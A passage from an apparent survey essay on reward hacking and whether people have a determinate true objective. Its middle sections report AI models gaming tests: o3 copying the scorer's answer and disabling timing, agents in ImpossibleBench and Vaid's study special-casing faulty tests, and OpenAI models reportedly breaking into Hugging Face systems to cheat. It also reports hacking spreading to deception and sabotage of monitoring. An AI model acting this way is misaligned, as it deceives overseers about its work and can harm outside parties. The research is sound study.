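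The reason can be seen in two dimensions, where policies of equal U lie on a straight line, and so do policies of equal V. If the two lines through a policy cross, one of the wedges between them contains points with higher U and lower V. Some available policy lies in that wedge when probabilities can vary continuously, but the wedge may be empty when there are only a few policies.

Skalse and colleagues state that a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem slightly. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, and the theorem fails if these descriptions all lie on one line. Any two rewards then agree completely or disagree completely, or one of them is constant. The paper also derives the result about random policies from a more general theorem, which covers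 mistakes in an AI system's model of the world as well as in its reward.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair as hackable even if the two disagree only on policies that training would never find. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could earn a low U but a high V by solving climate change. They say that a hackable pair is far from certain to be hacked.

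Later work therefore uses weaker standards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the unhackable standard "clearly too restrictive". It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward, and defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy in a way that leads to a low true reward. Optimising a reward unrelated to V may also lead to bad results, but the definition excludes this case because such a reward was never a reasonable proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition of Skalse and colleagues but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the repaired proxy. It proves that the repaired proxy is unhackable for that pair.

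### How accurate a proxy would have to be

A proxy that nearly always agrees with V can still be unsafe to maximise. Cross and colleagues imagine an AI system that controls two railway switches, which together have four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. If a proxy matches these values for the first three settings but assigns 1.0 to the collision, a system that maximises the proxy will cause the collision.

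With more settings, the proxy can be accurate on a larger share of them and still fail in the same way. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world of continuous quantities, a catastrophic proxy exists for every V and every level of accuracy short of perfection. They start with a copy of V and add a very narrow spike at the worst state, so that this state gets the highest score. The narrower the spike, the less likely a random test is to find it, but a powerful enough optimiser will end up there.

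The proof shows that such a proxy exists but does not estimate how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy unnatural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. To calculate the risk, a theorist would need the probability that training produces each possible proxy, which their model does not include.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures a proxy's accuracy by how many bits of information it contains about the true reward. Unless that number is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe. The paper also proves a result it calls Goldilocks' Law. Under fairly mild conditions, however few bits are available, there is a proxy that improves on the present state of affairs if people constrain the agent's capabilities enough.

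### What the models assume about V

| Model | What V is | What else the model assumes about V |
|---|---|---|
| Manheim and Garrabrant's four effects | A number for every state of a system | The regulator has this goal but knows too little to act on it |
| Error tails | A quantity that varies from option to option | It has a definite distribution, and in most results the error is independent of it |
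| Limited resources | A function of *n* features | More of any feature is better |
| Unhackable rewards | A reward for each action in each situation | The value of a policy is the average of its total reward |
| Catastrophic proxies | A number for every state of the world | It has a highest and a lowest level |

In all of these models, V is complete because it scores every state or policy, so any two can be compared. V is also fixed, so it does not change during optimisation. Wang and colleagues likewise use a single true reward to define reward hacking. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let people replace U repeatedly but keep V the same.

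The models also assume that adopting the proxy U does not change the true objective V. This assumption is different from the statistical independence of V and the error, which Majka and El-Mhamdi were able to drop. None of these models has a term for Nguyen's value capture.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever it has already shown them. The proxy, U, and the true objective, V, both measure how well the content fits the user's taste at the time, but U underestimates how easily that taste shifts. Across the algorithms they tried, U and V had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the algorithm with the highest U, 61,099, had a V of only 986, while another algorithm reached a V of 56,539. But V is a fixed formula that El-Mhamdi and Hoang chose, and it gives full credit for satisfying a taste that the algorithm produced. If they had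 measured satisfaction against the user's original taste, V would have been a different function, and they would have had to recalculate the gap.

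## Where does the true objective come from in AI experiments?

A theorist can prove things about the true objective V without computing it, but an experimenter who wants to plot V against the proxy U needs a source for the value of V on every output.

### A model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a language model's answers change as optimisation raises their score from a reward model. Asking people to judge the answers would have cost too much, because the effects are small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. They therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges and called it the "gold" model. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

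The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. A tenth of these comparisons were kept for testing, and the rest were used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Each smaller model was a proxy U, and the gold score was V.

They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers to a request and a program keeps the one with the highest U. They measured the amount of optimisation by D, the distance from the starting model that developers usually penalise in training. For best-of-*n*, D = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of D, and the starting model's average gold score counts as zero, two formulas fitted the results:

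Best-of-*n*: V = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: V = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constant α sets how fast V climbs at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Under the best-of-*n* formula, V peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2, V peaks at 1.25 when *d* = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises *d* to about 3.2 and lowers V to about 1.16, even though the chosen answers have a higher U.

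Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimise more. The usual penalty on D had about the same effect on V as stopping training early.

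Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy could not have caused the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal effect, in which selection reaches unfamiliar cases.

The gold model was itself trained on people's comparisons, and in ordinary training it would have been the proxy, so the experiment measures how far one reward model departs from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture a further gap, between the labels and what people intend. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI assumes "access to the true objective" and also sets aside the possibility that human preferences miss what people care about.

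The experiment's design makes this V determinate. The gold model always ranks any two answers with different scores the same way, so a fall in V cannot come from labellers changing their minds. Because the design guarantees this, the experiment is no evidence that people have a V of this kind.

It also misses any error the two models share. If both overrate long answers, training can make the answers longer while U and V rise together and readers grow more annoyed. Gao and colleagues give the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to real settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining several reward models well, by averaging or otherwise, reduces reward hacking, but that the hacking persists when the models share errors.

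Researchers have since found over-optimisation in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to Wang and colleagues, it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the largest permitted D, their theory says that the best achievable gain in V grows roughly as

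√min(log *M*, *K*)

Once the amount of optimisation, *K*, passes about log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, more optimisation cannot add much and may do harm. More data helps only slowly. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising *M* to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and one based on log *M* explained 99.0%, so those data barely distinguish the two. The results for larger proxies favoured the square root more clearly. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work, so four years after the original experiment, the gold scores still came from a model rather than from people.

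### How a team chose its target

A company building a product has no gold model to consult. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how one team decided what its model should predict. One of the two researchers worked for six months as a data scientist at a large American company and conducted more than 50 interviews. CarCorp is the study's pseudonym for the company's car-finance subsidiary.

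CarCorp collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan and sold them to car dealers as leads. A project manager wanted to use data science to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. The staff disagreed about what quality was. Some thought it depended on the applicant's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock.

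They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined a good lead as a person the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules for approving loans, the task became predicting which dealer would finance which applicant. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the data scientists said they could not build a model without that information.

The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team defined a good lead as one with a score above 500. Many leads fell in the 476–525 range, which includes scores on both sides of the cutoff, and the models could sort them only slightly better than chance. The company halted the project. A business analyst then attributed the failure to the difficulty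 of telling low credit scores apart, which had not been the project's original aim.

The two versions of the target would have treated applicants differently. Matching people to dealers would have given most applicants a chance with somebody, but would have repeated any bias in the dealers' past decisions. The cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to reject, but an applicant with a score of 490 might never have reached a dealer. The team did not openly debate these consequences. Cost and the available data influenced the choice much more.

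Passi and Barocas conclude that lead quality was "not a preexisting variable waiting to be measured". Their evidence supports this, but CarCorp had a more definite aim of keeping its dealers, and it could count how many renewed their contracts. An alignment researcher could call renewals V and treat every definition of a good lead as a proxy for them. That would give the company a usable objective, but it would leave out what happened to the applicants. Passi and Barocas picked this project because the work of choosing a target was especially visible in it, though they saw similar negotiations in others.

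### Criteria that change during grading

Even one person working alone may not know the criteria in advance. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool for developers who need automatic checks on a language model's outputs. The developer grades some outputs thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the tool selects the checks that agree best with those grades. This design depends on the grades being a fairly stable standard.

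Nine practitioners who tried the tool changed their standards as they used it. They needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading helped them work out which criteria they wanted, and some went back and revised earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and report that some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a person had seen. For example, someone who asks for short product descriptions may have no view about hashtags until they see a description full of them.

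This could mean that people discover a standard they already had, or that they form one as they grade. Researchers could try to distinguish between these by having similar people grade the same outputs in different orders. People discovering a standard should end up with much the same criteria whatever the order, whereas the criteria of people forming one might depend on which outputs they saw first. The study did not test this, and nine people would be too few to settle it.

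Either explanation is a problem for a reward model. If a labeller starts penalising hashtags halfway through, the early and late labels reflect different standards, and training fits a single score to both. The criteria of Gao's gold model could not change like this because its parameters were fixed.

### Tests that models hacked

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from cases where nobody seriously doubts what the task was for. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes several. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code compared the program's output with a correct answer and timed how long it took. Instead of doing the calculation, o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. The program also disabled the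 step that made the timing accurate, so it appeared to run almost instantly.

METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Older examples of reward hacking could be explained by the system's inability to represent what its designers wanted. For example, a program that learned to score points in a boat-racing game by going round in circles had no general knowledge of races. That explanation does not fit o3, which could describe the intended task correctly and still produced the hack.

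METR also added instructions to the prompt for another task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results.

| Addition to the prompt | Runs in which o3 planned a hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

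The table shows that hacking largely persisted when the objective was stated more clearly. With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is only two runs, so the table does not show that any of the instructions helped. People who took METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knew of only one who had hacked a test in this way. They had easier ways to cheat, however, such as starting the clock late.

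These rates come from tasks that invited hacking. METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across a broader set of tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks, perhaps because the model could read the whole scoring function on those tasks.

Judging the graphics-chip case requires little knowledge of V. Anyone can see that copying the scorer's answer is not a fast calculation, even if they cannot rank all the honest programs. In other cases, METR had to decide what counted as reward hacking. On one programming task, o3 often wrote code to read the answers from a file that did not contain them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have taught the habit, but admitted it was unclear whether looking for answers that do not exist is cheating. When METR asked o3 about its hacks on some other tasks, o3 reliably replied that they fit the user's intention.

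Rogero, who writes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects more recent cases. In an early version of a METR coding test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack about 80% of the time. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been assigned. The test-setters' objective could not plausibly have included breaking into another company.

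Whether a behaviour counts as a hack can depend on the purpose of the task. In June 2026 the software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known fixes that Claude had retrieved rather than worked out. This ruins the result for someone measuring Claude's ability, but a customer with a broken program might be delighted to have the published fix.

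Some failures can be obvious even when the goal is vague. Rogero reports that OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" personality, and that the reward model scored answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Training then spread these mentions to several models. OpenAI could tell something had gone wrong without defining nerdiness precisely.

### When a rule defines cheating

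Researchers who want to count cheating in thousands of runs cannot debate the purpose of each one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this by taking ordinary programming tasks and changing the tests to contradict the written description. If the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, for instance, an altered test might require it to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions tell the model to prioritise the description over the tests, so any program that passes must have broken the instructions.

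The count depends heavily on the wording of those instructions. On one set of tasks, a change of wording cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Under the loosest wording, the model had to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible. Counting a pass as cheating in that case assumes that the user cared more about the description than the tests, which the prompt had not made clear. Under the strictest wording, the model had to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of a harder set of tasks under similarly strict instructions, which make ambiguity a much weaker excuse. When Zhong and colleagues gave it a way to flag the problem and stop working, the rate fell to 9%.

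*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used tasks from this benchmark to study whether cheating spreads among AI agents, which are models that use tools to work on a task. The study included 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Every prompt ended with a rule against bypassing the tests or writing special code for particular test inputs. Each prompt also included an instruction to write ABORT and explain if the agent could not complete the task properly.

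For most of the experiments, Vaid identified cheats in two stages. A program flagged suspicious submissions that passed the faulty test. Language models then checked the flagged submissions against a written definition, without knowing which condition each came from. Code that named a particular test input counted as a cheat, but a general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest. In the first experiment, 78% of the program's flags were correct. After Vaid revised the program, at least 99% were correct in the next six experiments. V in this study is mostly a rule that separates cheats from honest submissions, so it does not rank one honest submission above another.

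In most of the experiments, the agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave teams a shared record of earlier submissions that automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents whose record showed a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

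The label affected behaviour even when agents had no example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

Vaid interprets the label as a kind of permission, like seeing other people break a rule with approval. The agents had conflicting signs of what was wanted from the written rule, which Vaid treats as the objective, and from the verdict of a faulty test. A new employee who saw managers praise work that broke the handbook might also wonder whether to believe the handbook or the managers.

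Permission cannot fully explain the cheating, because agents also learned a working method from the record. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents that saw a cheat still cheated. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the rule was clear enough for at least one model to follow every time.

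### Telling a model that a hack is acceptable

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when training rewards it for hacking. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

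Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model can then earn reward from a hack without going against its instructions, and the developers can still see which of their tests it can exploit. This reduced the spread from hacking to other bad behaviour.

Code that fools a test is useless to a customer whether or not the prompt permits the hack, and Anthropic presumably wanted working code in both cases. Permission does change whether the hack breaks an instruction. The result therefore suggests that the damage depended partly on what the hack meant in its context, and not only on the gap between the test score and working code. A model of reward hacking that contains only U and V cannot represent whether the hack was permitted.

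This could happen without the model holding a norm against cheating or feeling released from one. Training may strengthen whatever patterns go with hacking in a given context, and text about people who break rules often describes them doing other bad things too. Rogero says researchers poorly understand why the method works, and cites *Conditional misalignment* (2026) on the method's gaps. *Conditional misalignment* concerns interventions that can hide bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. Anthropic's researchers recommend the method as one defence among several.

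Permission also had opposite effects in the two studies. Vaid's agents cheated more when a label suggested that cheating was acceptable. Anthropic's method permits hacking during training to limit what the model learns from it. A developer using this method has to tell the model something other than what they want, so the prompt cannot serve as a record of V.

### Measuring how aligned a system is

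All these researchers had to specify a gold score, a rule or a judgement about a task's purpose before they could report a result. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the philosopher Travis LaCroix applies this point to the measurement of alignment itself. He argues that nobody can say whether a system is aligned without saying for whom, to what degree and by what standard. He adds that benchmarks don't avoid the problem of proxies, because they are proxies too.

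An objective enters a benchmark through the weights given to its parts. In *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking*, Waggoner (2026) treats an overall benchmark score as a weighted sum, the same form as the scores for the Orme Dam plans, and points out that developers set all the weights in standard benchmarks. Suppose that model A fixes 90% of the bugs it receives but reports only 40% of faulty tests, while model B fixes 70% and reports 95%. With equal weights, B scores 82.5 and A scores 65. If fixing bugs has a weight of 0.8 and reporting faulty tests 0.2, A scores 80 and B scores 75. Calling either model better aligned overall therefore requires a judgment about how much honesty about tests matters relative to fixing bugs.

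Waggoner proposes deriving the weights from surveys in which the people affected choose between trade-offs. Somebody then has to decide how much each group's answers should count.

The argument applies most strongly to overall scores. Vaid could report that 94% of agents broke a rule without deciding how much that should count against them, and METR could describe o3's hack without scoring it. Such findings still need a standard, but the standard can be as narrow as a ban on writing special code for test inputs. A reader who thinks the rule is unimportant can still accept the count, even if they ignore the conclusion drawn from it.

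LaCroix thinks full alignment is a coherent aim only for systems that have narrow, easily formalised targets and few direct stakeholders. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. For general-purpose systems, he replaces the single V with one for each "principal", his term for anyone a system acts for or affects. Yet his definition of misalignment still refers to "the true objective of the principal(s)". At CarCorp, one principal was a company whose staff kept changing their minds about what a good lead was.

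## Does a single person have a determinate true objective?

CarCorp's staff disagreed with one another, so the company unsurprisingly had no settled idea of a good lead. But even a single person may not have a determinate V. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the main methods of learning from human behaviour and feedback assume that a reward or utility function can represent a person's preferences. Three arguments count against this assumption: behaviour does not reveal such a function, nothing inside a person amounts to one, and some values have no common measure. These arguments leave much of a person's ranking of outcomes intact, but they make it doubtful that the ranking covers every pair.

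### What behaviour can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what somebody wants from what they do. Researchers usually assume that the person acts rationally apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, so an observer has to infer both the person's reward, R, which represents what they want, and their planner, *p*, which turns a reward into a policy. A planner and a reward fit a person whose policy is π if *p*(R) = π.

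Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this condition places no limit on R, even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Suppose a chess player, Maria, is keen but weak and often overlooks her opponent's bishops. Each of these readings predicts every move she will make.

| What Maria wants | How she chooses |
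|---|---|
| To win | She looks for strong moves but overlooks bishops |
| To lose | She picks moves that would suit the opposite aim, but overlooks bishops |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | She does it perfectly |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that gives a move for every position |

Maria's behaviour also fits a wish to lose, because two minus signs cancel. Let −*p* be a planner that reverses any reward and then plans as *p* would. Given the reward −R, it plans for R and so produces the same policy as *p* does given R. A chess assistant that interpreted her behaviour this way would help her lose. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever an assistant does, some reward that fits her behaviour would make the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

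Choosing the simplest reading would not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The program for the sensible reading can work out each of Maria's moves, so a slightly longer program could run it, copy the moves and add that she wants nothing. To get the reading on which she wants to lose, a programmer need only insert the minus signs. So none of the absurd readings is much more complicated than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the sensible reading is more complicated than some of the absurd ones. It has to record which moves are mistakes, and that information makes no difference to what she plays. All of these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which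 a single character stands for the sensible reading.

The theorem concerns what an observer can infer. To conclude that Maria has no determinate objective, one has to argue as follows:

1. If a person has a determinate V, their behaviour fixes it.
2. Behaviour fits any V whatever.
3. So nobody has a determinate V.

Armstrong and Mindermann establish the second premise, but one of their own examples casts doubt on the first. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which he can beat only if he has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the two compare hands. She may want Bob's money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. Each aim is the exact negative of the other, and both explain the call. If Alice were a computer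 program, someone could read her code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the parts of the code represent what their labels suggest, and the parts of a brain have no labels.

In practice, people would find out what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. This relies on ordinary assumptions, for example that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which wants are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They infer that people must share such assumptions because people often agree about one another's mistakes.

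More evidence about behaviour cannot replace the assumptions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one, and proposes that AI systems intervene instead of only watching. Interventions reveal more about how a person would act, but Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows all of this. Interventions therefore help only if the observer also assumes something about the kinds of bias people have.

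Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour assuming that many apparent mistakes are a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Maria may overlook bishops because checking every diagonal is tiring, whereas searching for strong moves in order to lose would be a strange use of effort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say only that this assumption may solve the problem, and Armstrong and Mindermann, who had considered similar ideas, thought them extremely difficult to apply. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead proposes learning how rewards lead to behaviour from cases where the rewards are already known, so somebody first has to establish what the people in those cases wanted.

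Economists need extra assumptions to infer people's rewards, even when those people plan well. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour does not fully determine the reward even when the observer knows how the person plans. If a person faces 10 situations with 3 options each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can make up for the missing 10 by assuming one restriction for each situation. Needing such assumptions is therefore normal and does not show that the person has no preferences.

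Ordinary assumptions rule out the hypothesis that Maria wants to lose, but they settle less about finer questions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Everyone can agree that the digits are irrelevant, but an observer who wants to know what a box of chocolates is really worth to someone has to choose how to ask, and any way of asking may influence the answer. People also disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle over choices between gambles, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

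### Whether anything exists before interpretation

Alice's code suggests that facts inside a person's head could settle what their behaviour leaves open. Charlie Steiner disagrees in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts on an alignment forum. He says that humans have no V, and that nobody has their values written in Fortran on the inside of their skull. Anyone who infers a person's values has to make choices. For example, a hypothetical smoker, Dana, says she wants to quit but buys cigarettes every morning.

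- The observer has to choose a state of the environment. Dana may want to quit when she is at home and want to smoke when she is with friends.
- The observer has to decide which physical system has the preferences. It could be Dana's whole body, including its craving for nicotine, or only the parts of her brain that make long-term plans.
- The observer needs a method of inference, which might give more weight to her words or to her purchases.
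- If the words and purchases conflict, the observer needs a way to resolve the conflict.
- The observer has to extend the result to new situations, such as one in which somebody invents a harmless cigarette.

Steiner argues that no single way of making these choices is privileged, and that different ways can lead to very different values. If so, the physical facts about Dana do not determine a single V. *Goodhart*, the last post of the series, allows that even someone who knew the exact state of Steiner's brain could find several acceptable accounts of what he wants. He thinks it would be wrong to treat one of them as true and the others as errors. In his view, a person has a "fuzzy blob of values that can be imputed to us".

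*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes preferences as layered across time and levels of abstraction, and holds that people partly construct them through interaction. Dana's wish for a cigarette this morning and her resolution to quit belong to different layers, and it is unclear which should have authority.

A reader objected in the comments that Steiner's list shows only that a person's values are hard to find or define, not that they do not exist. The reader thought it uncontroversial and boring that no model of a person as pursuing goals fits perfectly. The interesting claim would be that no such model fits well enough, and the reader thought Steiner had not argued for that. Another reader saw no problem with preferences that vary with the environment, as long as a person has coherent preferences within each environment and about which environment to be in. Steiner replied that people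 do not act like consistent maximisers even within a single environment.

The objection about difficulty is right that a fact can be hard to discover and still be definite, like the number of coins at the bottom of a lake. But Steiner's claim is about an observer who already knows all the physical facts. If people drained the lake and still reached different totals, they would probably be disagreeing about what counts as a coin, such as whether to include fairground tokens, and more searching would not settle that.

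Steiner still has to show that several readings of a person remain acceptable given all the facts. He mostly argues for this by challenging his opponents to compare their preferred method of finding a person's values with reasonable alternatives. Even if he is right, the readings may agree about many comparisons. On any sensible reading, Dana would rather miss one cigarette than break her leg, so there is a fact about how she ranks those outcomes. But there may be no fact about whether she prefers a long life without cigarettes to a slightly shorter one with them.

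### Values with no common measure

A person could have perfectly clear values and still be unable to rank some options. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined somebody choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either, because a slight improvement to the legal career would not make it the better choice. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the general form of this reasoning, which Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument. Let L be the legal career, C the musical career, and L⁺ the legal career with a slightly higher salary.

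1. L is neither better nor worse than C.
2. L⁺ is better than L.
3. L⁺ is not better than C.
4. So L is neither better than C, nor worse, nor equally good.

No function V that gives each career a single real number can represent these judgements. If neither of two real numbers is larger, they are equal. Neither career is better, so V(L) = V(C). The higher salary is an improvement, so V(L⁺) > V(L). Then V(L⁺) > V(C), so the better-paid legal career would be better than the musical one, which contradicts the third judgement. A real-valued V would still fail if we denied that an option better than one of two equals must also be better than the other, because real numbers obey that rule.

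Giving each career two scores can represent incomplete preferences, which a single score cannot. Suppose that L scores 8 for income and 2 for artistic fulfilment, L⁺ scores 8.1 and 2, and C scores 3 and 9. One career counts as better than another if and only if it scores at least as high on both measures and higher on at least one. Then L⁺ is better than L, but neither is better or worse than C. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this kind, which keep hard choices visible. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite empirical studies from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

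Refusing to trade one thing for another, as the Yavapai did with their land, does not by itself make two values incommensurable in this sense. The philosopher James Griffin called it "trumping" when any amount of one value outranks any amount of another, and Andersson and Hsieh note that both values can still be measured on a precise scale in such cases.

Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that two options, such as careers in accounting and skydiving, can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until one is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks such a small difference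 cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Parity would make it easier to explain how a person can choose rationally, but a single real-valued V could not represent it, because one real number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another.

Defenders of a complete ranking can say that one career is better, or the two are equal, and the person does not know which. This is plausible for most real choices, since people rarely know how a career will turn out. It is less plausible if the person has a full account of both lives and still cannot rank them. They would then have to be ignorant of how much the two lives are worth, not of what would happen in them.

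Others, including the philosopher John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. A man with thinning hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting his hairs would not settle it. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether law is better than music for this person. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, contends that the argument cannot distinguish incomparable options from options whose ranking is indeterminate for this reason. Broome goes further, arguing that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but critics have offered many counterexamples to a principle he relies on.

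Philosophers care whether the gap comes from incommensurability or vagueness, but either would count against a determinate V. If "better" is vague, a function that ranks law higher and one that ranks music higher may both be acceptable ways of making the word precise. Nothing about the person then makes either function their true objective. Only the reply from ignorance allows for a fact about which career is better.

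One real gap is enough for the small-improvement argument to rule out a V that ranks everything, but the argument does not show how common such gaps are. Options that differ in kind can sometimes be compared. For example, a successful legal career is plainly better than a miserable, unpaid one as a clarinettist.

### What a person would want on reflection

The best candidate for a determinate V is what a person would want after learning all the relevant facts and thinking them through. The best-known version is in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete information and unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and calls the result A⁺. According to *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Metapsychology's review of Railton's essays, he then asks what A⁺ "would want his nonidealized self A to want". He does not ask what A⁺ wants for himself, because the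 two may have different needs. For example, a difficult theorem may be no use to A, a labourer with little schooling, even if A⁺ has come to love proving theorems.

Railton hoped to base a person's good on natural facts that do not depend on anyone's opinion. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that his analysis can achieve all its goals. But the analysis does explain how people can be mistaken about what is good for them, which an account based on their present choices cannot easily do.

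*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a similar standard for a future AI system. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. A person's extrapolated volition is roughly what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The full proposal combines the volitions of all humankind, but it begins with individuals.

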